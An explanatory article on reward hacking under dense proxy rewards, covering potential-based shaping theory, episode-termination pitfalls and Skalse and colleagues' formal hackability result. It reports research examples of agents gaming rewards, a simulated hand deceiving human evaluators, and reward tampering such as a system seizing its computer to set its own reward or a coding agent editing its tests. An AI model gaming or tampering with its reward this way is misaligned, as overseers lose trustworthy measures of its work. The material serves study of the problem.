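# Reward hacking under dense proxy rewards: why shaped objectives can be gamed

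## What a dense proxy reward is and why designers use one

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. People write the rule that produces the reward, and it is usually a compromise between what they want and what the agent can learn from. Reward hacking happens when the agent earns a high reward under that rule but does poorly at what the rule was meant to encourage.

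A designer who wants a robot to learn to leave a room through a door could give it one point for going through. But a robot that starts out moving at random may need a very long time to earn that point even once, so the designer adds a small reward for every step that brings the robot closer to the door. The robot now learns quickly, but it may learn to step towards the door, step back, and step towards it again. It earns reward for each approach and loses none for backing away, so by repeating these steps it can collect as much reward as a robot that leaves, or more.

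*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) analyses a distance-based bonus in a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where reaching the goal earns at most 1 point. The agent gets a bonus each time it reduces its straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, and the bonuses for the whole trip add up to about 1. The agent can also collect bonuses by pacing between two neighbouring cells. Each round takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around twice, and earns about 0.118. With later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones, pacing forever is worth about 2.0, roughly the same as walking to the goal.

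### The vocabulary

A state is the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and the direction it faces. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. The rule can involve chance, such as moving forward with probability 0.7 and turning otherwise. Training means changing the policy. An episode is one run from start to finish.

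Rewards arrive at different times, and most algorithms give the later ones less weight. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The return of an episode is the discounted sum

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the value of a policy is its expected return, meaning the average over whatever is random in the policy and the environment. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that an agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The figure of 2.0 for the pacing agent comes from the same sum: payments of 0.118, six steps apart, add up to $0.118/(1-0.99^6)$.

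The same terms carry over to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one), the policy as the model itself, and an episode as one complete response. The discount factor is usually 1. Typically the only reward comes at the end, often from a check on the outcome, such as whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. A reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward.

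The true reward scores behaviour exactly as the designer intends. Often nobody can write it down, and even when someone can, it may come too rarely to learn from. The proxy reward is the function that the training algorithm uses instead.

The other distinction is between sparse and dense rewards. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define a reward's density as the share of all possible transitions between states that give more than the base amount, normally zero. A reward is sparse if that share is above zero but far below one. They set no cut-off, so the definition is more useful for comparing rewards than for classifying them. The single point for going through the door is a sparse reward, while the reward for every approach is dense.

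How often a reward arrives is a separate question from whether it is the right one. A trading program rewarded with its actual profit each day has a dense reward that may well be the true one, while a reward for passing a test suite that misses some errors is a sparse proxy. But dense rewards tend to be proxies, because designers mostly use them when they cannot get the agent to learn from the sparse reward they trust.

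### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices and gives 1 point only if all ten are right. An agent that guesses succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about once in 1,024 episodes. Every other episode scores zero, whether the agent got nine choices right or none. An algorithm that improves a policy by comparing better episodes with worse ones has nothing to compare when every episode in a batch scores zero. With 64 episodes per batch, this happens in about 94% of early batches. With twenty choices, the chance of success falls to about one in a million per episode.

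If the agent instead receives a tenth of a point for each correct choice, an episode with seven correct choices scores higher than one with four, so almost every episode provides some information. The task still requires ten correct choices, but the agent can improve on one without having solved the other nine.

Yang and colleagues describe the same arithmetic in language-model reasoning, where the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) illustrates this with a video-generating model trained on puzzles and rewarded only for full success. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

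Agents can sometimes learn well from a sparse reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a fixed penalty per step and a large reward on arrival, it learned more slowly than with a reward for each useful rotation, but it reached the same final performance. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), language models learned to put parts of a document back in order. Rewarding only the exact order worked about as well as partial credit on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but clearly worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The benefit of a dense reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, and probably most of all on how often the agent succeeds before training begins.

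Density itself is also the wrong target. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small environment with 101 transitions, three of which gave a reward, and then removed unrewarded transitions one at a time. Each removal raised the density, but an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often. In another of their environments, agents had to cross two laser beams on the way out. Rewarding agents at the moment of crossing sped up learning a great deal, but delaying that reward by up to four steps reduced the benefit, even though the density stayed the same.

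Prompt feedback on the steps that matter helps an agent learn. But the designer has to decide beforehand which steps those are, and any mistake in that judgement becomes part of the reward.

### Shaping, replacing and learning a reward

People use "dense reward" and "reward shaping" loosely, for arrangements that fail in different ways.

Reward shaping in the strict sense adds a bonus $F$ to the base reward $R$ and trains the agent on $R + F$. If $R$ is the true reward, the agent is still rewarded for the outcome, and any distortion has to come from the bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that one family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. The bonus for approaching the door falls outside that family because the robot loses none of it when it retreats.

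A designer can also replace the true reward with a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fighting game in which the natural reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Standard algorithms could not learn to play well from it, so the researchers trained on a weighted sum of damage dealt, damage taken and a bonus for winning. They chose this sum to agree with the win rate, but they also note that users can change the weights to make the agent more or less aggressive. The sum can still agree with the win rate after such a change only if the new weights favor a different player among those that win equally often, and a weighted sum does not guarantee this. *Tev* (2026), on software agents that carry out long tasks, handles this more carefully. Its reward rises as the agent produces more of the correct intermediate and final files, but any attempt that passes the final check outscores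 any that fails.

A learned reward model replaces the hand-written formula with a second model trained to predict scores, usually from people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. It may be sparse, giving one score for a whole response, or dense, like a process reward model, which scores each step of a language model's answer. Its errors come from the judgements it learned from and from how it extends them to new cases, so a proof about additive bonuses doesn't rule them out. For example, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluators believed it was grasping the object.

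### How a dense reward comes apart from the goal

There are four main routes, and a single badly built reward can take several of them at once.

- The agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, as the pacing robot does, until the loop is worth more than the exit.
- Many small terms can outweigh the outcome, so that a walking robot with penalties for energy use, jerky motion and hard contact does best by standing still.
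- A measurement can stand in for the thing wanted: in a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it.
- The designer can leave a consideration out, for example by rewarding a robot arm for moving objects and forgetting to mention breakage.

Repeatable bonuses and small terms that add up are problems particular to dense rewards, but bad measurements and omissions can spoil sparse rewards too. Yang and colleagues argue in a survey that dense rewards are still more vulnerable to reward hacking because each added term gives the policy something else to exploit. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

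Omissions are hard to avoid, even for careful designers. According to Roy, a designer writes a reward with particular scenarios in mind, and an agent exploring a large environment will sooner or later reach situations outside them. Adding a term to fix an omission is also risky, because rewards accumulate over time, discounting changes their weight, and the new term trades off against the old ones in ways that are hard to predict.

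In all four cases the reward function works as written. In reward tampering, by contrast, the agent interferes with whatever computes or delivers the reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of an advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. They treat tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming, their term for satisfying the letter of an objective without its intent. Tampering should still be kept separate from reward hacking because the remedies differ. Reward hacking calls for a better reward function, while tampering calls for securing the system that computes and delivers the reward. Some cases fall between the two, such as a coding agent that edits the tests that grade it.

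Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Reward hacking is the case where the measure is a proxy reward and a training algorithm optimizes it. We can't tell from the law alone which proxies will fail or how badly.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied those questions in four ways, and the results are easy to misread as contradictory. One is to write proofs, which cover whole classes of policies at once. In the best-known analysis of this kind, Skalse and colleagues (2022) asked whether any change of policy could raise the proxy value while lowering the true one. A proof that such a change exists does not show that a learning algorithm would find it.

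In a controlled experiment on two grid-world tasks, Khabibullaev and Dandekar varied only the reward and observed what the agents learned. None of the 20 agents they trained with the approach bonus learned its task. The experiment covered only one algorithm and two very small worlds.

Observed cases of specification gaming come from people who ran into it unexpectedly while building something else. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020. Their collection shows that the problem is real and varied, but it cannot be used to estimate how often dense rewards are gamed, because people rarely write up the ones that work. Drawing on studies of people who write rewards, Roy describes reward design as a manual process of intuition and trial and error, in which designers must retrain an agent to convergence to test each revision.

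## What is proved about shaping bonuses

The pacing robot accumulates reward because retreating carries no penalty, and a designer can prevent this by penalizing the retreat. Ng and colleagues formalized this idea in their theorem on potential-based shaping, which holds in any environment.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential. The score can be anything, but a useful one rises as the agent gets closer to finishing the task. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

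$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Apart from the discount factor $\gamma$, the bonus $F$ is the rise in potential from one state to the next. Moving to a state with higher potential adds reward, and moving back subtracts about as much. By the theorem, a policy is optimal under $R + F$ exactly when it is optimal under the base reward $R$ alone.

The quickest way to see why is to add up the bonuses along a path. Over three steps the discounted sum is

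$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)].$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Only the two ends survive. Over $T$ steps the sum telescopes in the same way:

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

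In an endless episode, with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. This term depends only on the agent's starting state, so it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

Ng and colleagues proved the theorem using the Bellman equation for $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The equation sets $Q^*(s,a)$ equal to the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging turns the equation for $R$ into the equation for $R + F$, with $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ as its solution. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in $s$, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

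They also noted that the same shift applies to any policy, optimal or not. So near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, and no change of policy can raise the shaped value while lowering the base value. The terms cancel on every path, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, so the result also holds for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives another proof, which doesn't follow individual paths at all. It works with visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. To get a policy's value, one multiplies the visit counts by the rewards and adds up. An agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, so for every state

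$$\text{visits} = \text{probability of starting there} + \gamma \times \text{arrivals}.$$

The bonus adds $\gamma\Phi(s)$ for each arrival in $s$ and subtracts $\Phi(s)$ for each visit. By the equation above, these cancel except for a term that depends on the starting probabilities, which no policy can change.

### A corridor with two kinds of bonus

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal ten steps down a corridor, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. The reward arrives on the tenth step, so walking straight to the goal has a discounted return of $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. Pacing back and forth without reaching the goal has a return of 0.

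Now the designer adds 0.1 for every step closer and charges nothing for stepping back. Walking to the goal collects ten bonuses, which are worth about 0.96 after discounting, so the total rises to about 1.87. But an agent that steps forward and back forever collects 0.1 on every second step, and that is worth

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03.$$

Pacing overtakes walking within 48 steps. An even better policy is to walk nine steps, stop next to the goal and pace there, which is worth about 5.41. Someone watching only those nine steps would think the agent had learned the task.

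Let the potential be $\Phi = -\text{distance}/10$, which is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. A first step forward earns a bonus of $0.99 \times (-0.9) + 1 = 0.109$, and stepping back again earns −0.09. The discounted bonuses add up to exactly 1 whether the agent walks to the goal, paces forever, or stands still at the start and collects 0.01 per step.

| Bonus | Walking to the goal | Pacing forever | Advantage of walking |
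|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 per step closer, no charge for retreat | 1.87 | 5.03 | −3.16 |
| Potential-based, $\Phi = -\text{distance}/10$ | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The potential-based bonus adds 1 to both policies, so the advantage of walking is the same as without any bonus.

Nothing here depends on the corridor being straight, or on distance being the measure of progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove the general case. Take any loop of $L$ steps that returns to its starting state. The potential ends where it began, so its rises and falls along the way must be equal in total. A bonus that pays for the rises and ignores the falls therefore earns half of all the movement:

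$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\max\bigl(0,\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\bigl|\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr|.$$

The total bonus is positive on every loop along which the potential varies, and the agent can repeat the loop any number of times. A more accurate measure of progress doesn't prevent this. Even if the designer replaced straight-line distance with the true walking distance around obstacles, the agent would still gain a net bonus by stepping forward and back. Ng and colleagues traced known failures, such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, to bonuses outside the potential-based family.

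The factor $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to leave out, since $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ looks like the natural way to write "progress". Without it, an agent that gains 0.1 now and loses 0.1 one step later has a net gain of 0.001, because the loss is discounted. In the corridor, repeating this adds up to only 0.05 over an endless episode and does no harm. The net gain is larger in an environment where the agent can raise $\Phi$ quickly and delay lowering it for a long time. Grześ notes that with this variant the designer would have to fit the bonus to the environment's transition probabilities to be sure of preserving the best policy.

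### Why no other form is always safe

The theorem has a converse that is often overstated. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any change outside the family may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. So every bonus outside the family fails for some combination of environment and base reward, but it may not fail in the designer's actual environment.

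In the corridor, if the designer cuts the one-sided bonus from 0.1 to 0.02, walking to the goal is worth about 1.10 and the best way of pacing forever is worth about 1.08. The bonus is now harmless even though it is still not potential-based, but only because the goal reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the goal reward were 0.5, walking would be worth about 0.65 and pacing from the start about 1.01. With the original goal reward and $\gamma = 0.999$, pacing would be worth about 10. Designers need the potential-based form unless they know these numbers, in which case they can choose a safe bonus of any shape.

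Grześ gives another safe exception, a bonus whose expected size is the same for every action in every state. Whether a bonus meets this condition depends on the transition probabilities, so checking it also requires knowledge of the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* call the result of Ng and colleagues a partial converse, because its proof makes an assumption about the transitions, and mention a similar result under weaker assumptions. They also credit Porteus with work of this kind as early as 1975. Even so, a designer who uses another form of bonus has to justify it case by case.

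### Where an episode ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which vanishes in an endless episode. Most training uses episodes that end, so the term depends on the final state, which the agent can influence.

Grześ gives an example in which a bonus of exactly the form that the theorem requires still reverses the agent's preference between two exits. The first exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the agent receives $100 + 10\gamma$ for taking the first exit and $1000\gamma$ for taking the second. It therefore prefers the second exit whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it receives 990 for the second exit and about 110 for the first.

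The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops in. The bonus on the last step then cancels everything the agent has gained or lost from changes in potential. Giving no bonus on the final step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work, because a designer could put the same misleading potentials on the states just before the exits. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

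Time limits need the same care. Suppose the designer stops every corridor episode after 20 steps and leaves the potential as it is. An agent that ends up one step from the goal has collected about 0.92 in bonuses, and one that ends up at the start has collected 0.18. The bonuses therefore reward being close to the goal when the episode ends, which the base reward does not. In long episodes, discounting makes this error small. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential in place at a limit of 324 steps, where the final potential is multiplied by $0.99^{324}$, or about 0.04. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, this factor stays at 1 however long the response is.

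Without discounting, Ng and colleagues' theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state, after which there is no more reward.

### A potential as a set of first guesses

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) found that for a common class of algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates before training. Q-learning, the algorithm he analysed, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken a little towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate in the next state.

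Wiewiora compared two such learners. The first receives the bonus, while the second instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry in its table. When the first learner updates an entry, the bonus contributes $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the correction. The second learner's correction contains the same two terms because its estimate for the next state includes $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the estimate it subtracts includes $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both learners therefore always change their tables by the same amounts.

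The two learners' tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for all actions in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, including the rule that always takes the action with the highest estimate and the common variants that sometimes explore. The two learners behave identically under any such rule. The result also holds for Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and for other methods that update estimates from later estimates.

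This helps explain the theorem, since experience eventually corrects a first guess. It also shows how a poor potential can do harm even though it preserves the optimal policy, because the agent may take a very long time to learn that policy. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal as fast as possible. In these tasks, if the initial estimates are too low, finding the goal even once may take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimates haven't yet been lowered by experience.

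Ng and colleagues suggested a potential close to the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, the return from state $s$ under the best policy. In the corridor, $V^*$ is $0.99^{d-1}$ at distance $d$ from the goal. If the potential is $V^*$ itself, the base reward and bonus sum to exactly zero for every step towards the goal, including the last, and to about −0.02 for every step away. An agent could then solve the task by looking only one step ahead. However, a designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train the agent.

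### Potentials that change and bonuses with memory

The original theorem covers a fixed score attached to states. Designers often want to reward the agent for trying a particular action, or to give it a novelty reward that fades as it sees more. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reviews how researchers have extended the theorem to such cases.

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change from one step to the next, as long as the bonus is $\gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$, where $t$ and $t'$ are the times at which the agent is in $s$ and $s'$. Each potential is still added once and subtracted once, evaluated at the same time, so the sum telescopes. However, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no single set of initial values can replace a potential that keeps changing.

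If the potential $\Phi(s,a)$ depends on the action as well as the state, the sum of the bonuses still contains the term $-\Phi(s,a)$, which differs between the actions the agent is choosing from. The agent therefore has to add the potential back to its estimates before it compares them. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learned such a potential during training from any advice a person gave. They claimed that the agent could skip the correction if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this claim was wrong, because the remaining term depends on the potential when the agent chooses, and by then training has moved it away from zero.

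Behboudian and colleagues worked out the missing correction, but in their tests, applying the correction stopped good advice from speeding up learning. Their own method pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in training and gradually reduces the push to zero, so the optimal policy stays the same.

The potential can also change between training updates. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's own current value estimate, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, as the potential. They prove for agents that store their estimates in a table that learning converges, and that the best policy stays the same, when

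$$-1 < \eta < \frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the upper limit is about 0.005. But in the paper's tests on Atari games, where a neural network replaces the table, the best setting overall was around 2. That is outside the proven range for every discount factor, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method worked there.

Forbes and colleagues study bonuses that depend on the agent's whole history, such as curiosity rewards for reaching situations the agent cannot predict. These rewards are known to make an agent stop exploring a maze to watch a screen of flashing random images. Their simplest method gives the agent its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts their discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 received 100 steps before the end leads to a deduction of $0.1/0.99^{100}$, or about 0.27, and the two cancel in the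 return. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later, a condition that most curiosity rewards meet.

In this method, as in all safe shaping, the bonus adds nothing to the total reward over a whole episode, so it can only help while the agent hasn't yet learned that. Forbes and colleagues therefore regard the late deduction as an advantage, because an agent takes longer to connect a deduction at the end with something it did much earlier. The same delay can also mislead the agent into treating late states as bad. The researchers reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus, which leaves less to deduct at the end. Their general version lets the designer spread the deductions over the episode. If each bonus is deducted in the same step it is given, the method is perfectly safe but provides no guidance.

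### What the guarantee leaves open

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates the question of whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original from the question of whether the shaped task is easier to solve. The theorem and its extensions answer the first question. There is much less theory on the second, and it covers only particular constructions.

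The gap exists because training algorithms don't see the discounted return of a whole episode directly. PPO, a widely used algorithm, works with the rewards of single steps and with sums over short stretches, and programmers usually rescale the rewards before it sees them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the bonus to show what can go wrong:

$$F(s,s') = [\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (\gamma - 1)\Phi(s').$$

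The first part measures progress, and the second is a small reward on every step, which is positive when the potential is negative and larger the further the agent is from the goal. In the corridor, an agent that stands still at the start for 324 steps collects 3.24 without discounting, while one that walks to the goal collects about 2.05, including the goal reward. With discounting, walking to the goal has the higher return, but an algorithm that handles rewards in short stretches may not weight them as the theorem requires.

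Raising every potential by 1, except at the goal, removes the bonus for standing still at the start. It also subtracts 0.9 from the reward for the last step, leaving only 0.1 for reaching the goal. The best policy is the same in both versions, but the agent gets quite different feedback while learning it.

The same problem is worse with dangerous states. Suppose there is a pit halfway down the corridor, and falling in ends the episode with no reward. The pit is a terminal state, so its potential has to be zero. With the original potential, an agent five steps from the goal gets a bonus of 0.5 for falling in and about 0.10 for the next step forward. The bonuses total 1 over the episode either way, but only an agent that reaches the goal also gets the goal reward, so falling in is never optimal. An agent that has not yet learned this may still be drawn to the pit by the larger immediate bonus.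 Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted more deaths early in training for this reason and found them in their experiments.

Potential-based shaping prevents the bonus from adding a new error, but it can't correct an error in the base reward. Suppose the sensor at the end of the corridor has a fault that lets the agent trigger it by hitting a wall panel, which the agent reaches on its sixth step. Without shaping, hitting the panel is worth about 0.95 and walking to the goal 0.91. With the potential-based bonus, the values are 1.95 and 1.91, so the agent prefers the panel as strongly as before. If the potential speeds up learning as intended, the agent may learn to hit the panel sooner. When a designer replaces the true reward instead of adding to it, the theorem applies only if the replacement differs from the true reward by a potential-based term.

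## The 2022 analysis by Skalse and colleagues

Few dense proxies differ from the true reward only by a potential-based term. Weighted sums of damage and wins for a fighting agent, rewards with an added energy penalty, and scores from a learned model all differ in other ways. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy of any kind. Their paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* at NeurIPS), gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. Its main theorem is that when an agent can choose from a wide enough range of policies, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally.

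### The definition of a hackable pair

Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the value of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward and $J_T(\pi)$ for its value under the true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi') < J_T(\pi).$$

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. Ties don't count as hacking, so the proxy value of an unhackable pair may rise while the true value stays the same. Whether a pair is hackable depends on the environment and the set of policies considered.

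Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, so a change of policy that raises one never lowers the other. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so no change of policy can raise or lower it. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

Skalse and colleagues considered every possible change of policy, not only whether the best policy under the proxy also does well under the true reward. Training often stops at a policy that is far from the best, and better training can then change the agent's behaviour abruptly. They mention a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. They also cite cases in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed. Since nobody can predict which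 policies an agent will pass through, they made no assumption about its path.

The corridor from the previous section shows how much stricter this is. With a bonus of 0.02 for each step closer, the best policy was still to walk straight to the goal, while walking up to it and pacing there was worth about 1.08. Another agent hesitates at the start, setting off with probability 0.1 at each step, and then walks to the goal. The delay lowers its value to about 1.01 with the bonus and 0.84 without it. The pacing agent has a higher proxy value than the hesitant one but a true value of zero, so the pair of reward functions is hackable even though the proxy has the right optimum.

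### A robot that cleans three rooms

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, and its value is the sum of the rewards for those rooms. The notation [1, 2, 3] means a reward of 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen.

Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. If one choice of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, it includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom. The other choice can make up at most one point by including the kitchen, so it can tie under the true reward but never score higher. The proxy and the true reward are therefore an unhackable pair.

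If the designer forgets the bedroom as well, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic scores 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. Their true values are 1 and 2, respectively, so the proxy and true reward functions are a hackable pair.

A designer can also include every room but ignore differences in importance. With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2] and a proxy of [1, 1, 1], the robot scores higher for cleaning more rooms. This is safe because any two rooms have a true value of at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy (2 versus 1), but has a lower true value (2.5 versus 3).

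Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a designer can omit details if all of them together matter less than any single detail that remains. This works when the remaining rooms have equal rewards, but it can fail when they don't. If the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.1 for the bedroom and 0.5 for the kitchen, the rule allows the designer to omit the kitchen. The proxy then scores cleaning the bedroom at 1.1 and cleaning both the attic and kitchen at 1, although the true value of cleaning both is 1.5. So the omitted rewards also have to be small compared with the differences between the remaining options.

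Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for this example and concluded that a designer has to check every pair of room choices. Three rooms give 8 choices and 28 pairs. Twenty rooms would give about a million choices and more than 500 billion pairs.

### Why a wide range of policies leaves no safe proxy

Even the two safe proxies become hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans each room with its own probability. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], a robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5, while one that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0. Under the true reward [1, 1, 1], they score 0.5 and 1. The proxies were safe in the original example only because the robot had to clean a whole room or none of it.

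The general argument relies on the formula for a policy's value in terms of its visit counts,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count for action $a$ in state $s$. The value is therefore linear in the visit counts. If each policy is a point in space, with its visit counts as coordinates, then a reward function is an arrow, and the value rises at a constant rate in the arrow's direction.

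Suppose there are just two rooms, the attic and the bedroom, with a proxy reward of (1, 0) and a true reward of (1, 1). Moving the visit counts in the direction (1, −2) means cleaning the attic a little more often and cleaning the bedroom less often, by twice as much. For example, a robot that cleaned each room with probability 0.5 might switch to 0.6 for the attic and 0.3 for the bedroom. Its proxy value would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and its true value would fall from 1.0 to 0.9.

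Such a direction exists whenever the two arrows point in different directions. Shorten or lengthen each arrow to length 1 and subtract the true reward's arrow from the proxy's:

$$d = \frac{R_P}{\lVert R_P\rVert} - \frac{R_T}{\lVert R_T\rVert}.$$

If $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows, a small step along $d$ raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, both in proportion to $1-\cos\theta$. This happens unless the arrows point the same way, in which case each reward is a positive multiple of the other.

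A full proof has to deal with two complications. First, visit counts can't move in every direction, because an agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. The proof therefore has to compare the rewards only along the directions in which the counts can move. Second, training changes action probabilities and affects the visit counts only indirectly. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy gives every action some probability, the agent can still move its visit counts slightly in any feasible direction by slightly adjusting those probabilities.

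Theorem 1 applies to sets of policies that contain an open subset. A set contains an open subset if it includes at least one policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. The theorem shows that any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set are equivalent on it, provided the environment has a finite number of states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. One such policy is enough because values are linear in the visit counts, so rewards that agree on every small change around that policy agree on the whole set.

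Skalse and colleagues state the result more loosely in the abstract, where they write that two rewards can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. Under the theorem, equivalent rewards are also unhackable. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank. This difference matters for shaping because a potential-based bonus produces an equivalent reward.

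A shorter proof works for agents whose choices can depend on their whole history. If a pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. An agent can toss a biased coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, this mixture's proxy value and true value both rise steadily from lowest to highest. So any other policy $\pi$ has the same proxy value as the mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$, and the same true value as the mixture at some $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them does better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. In an unhackable pair, then, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for every policy, so the rewards are equivalent.

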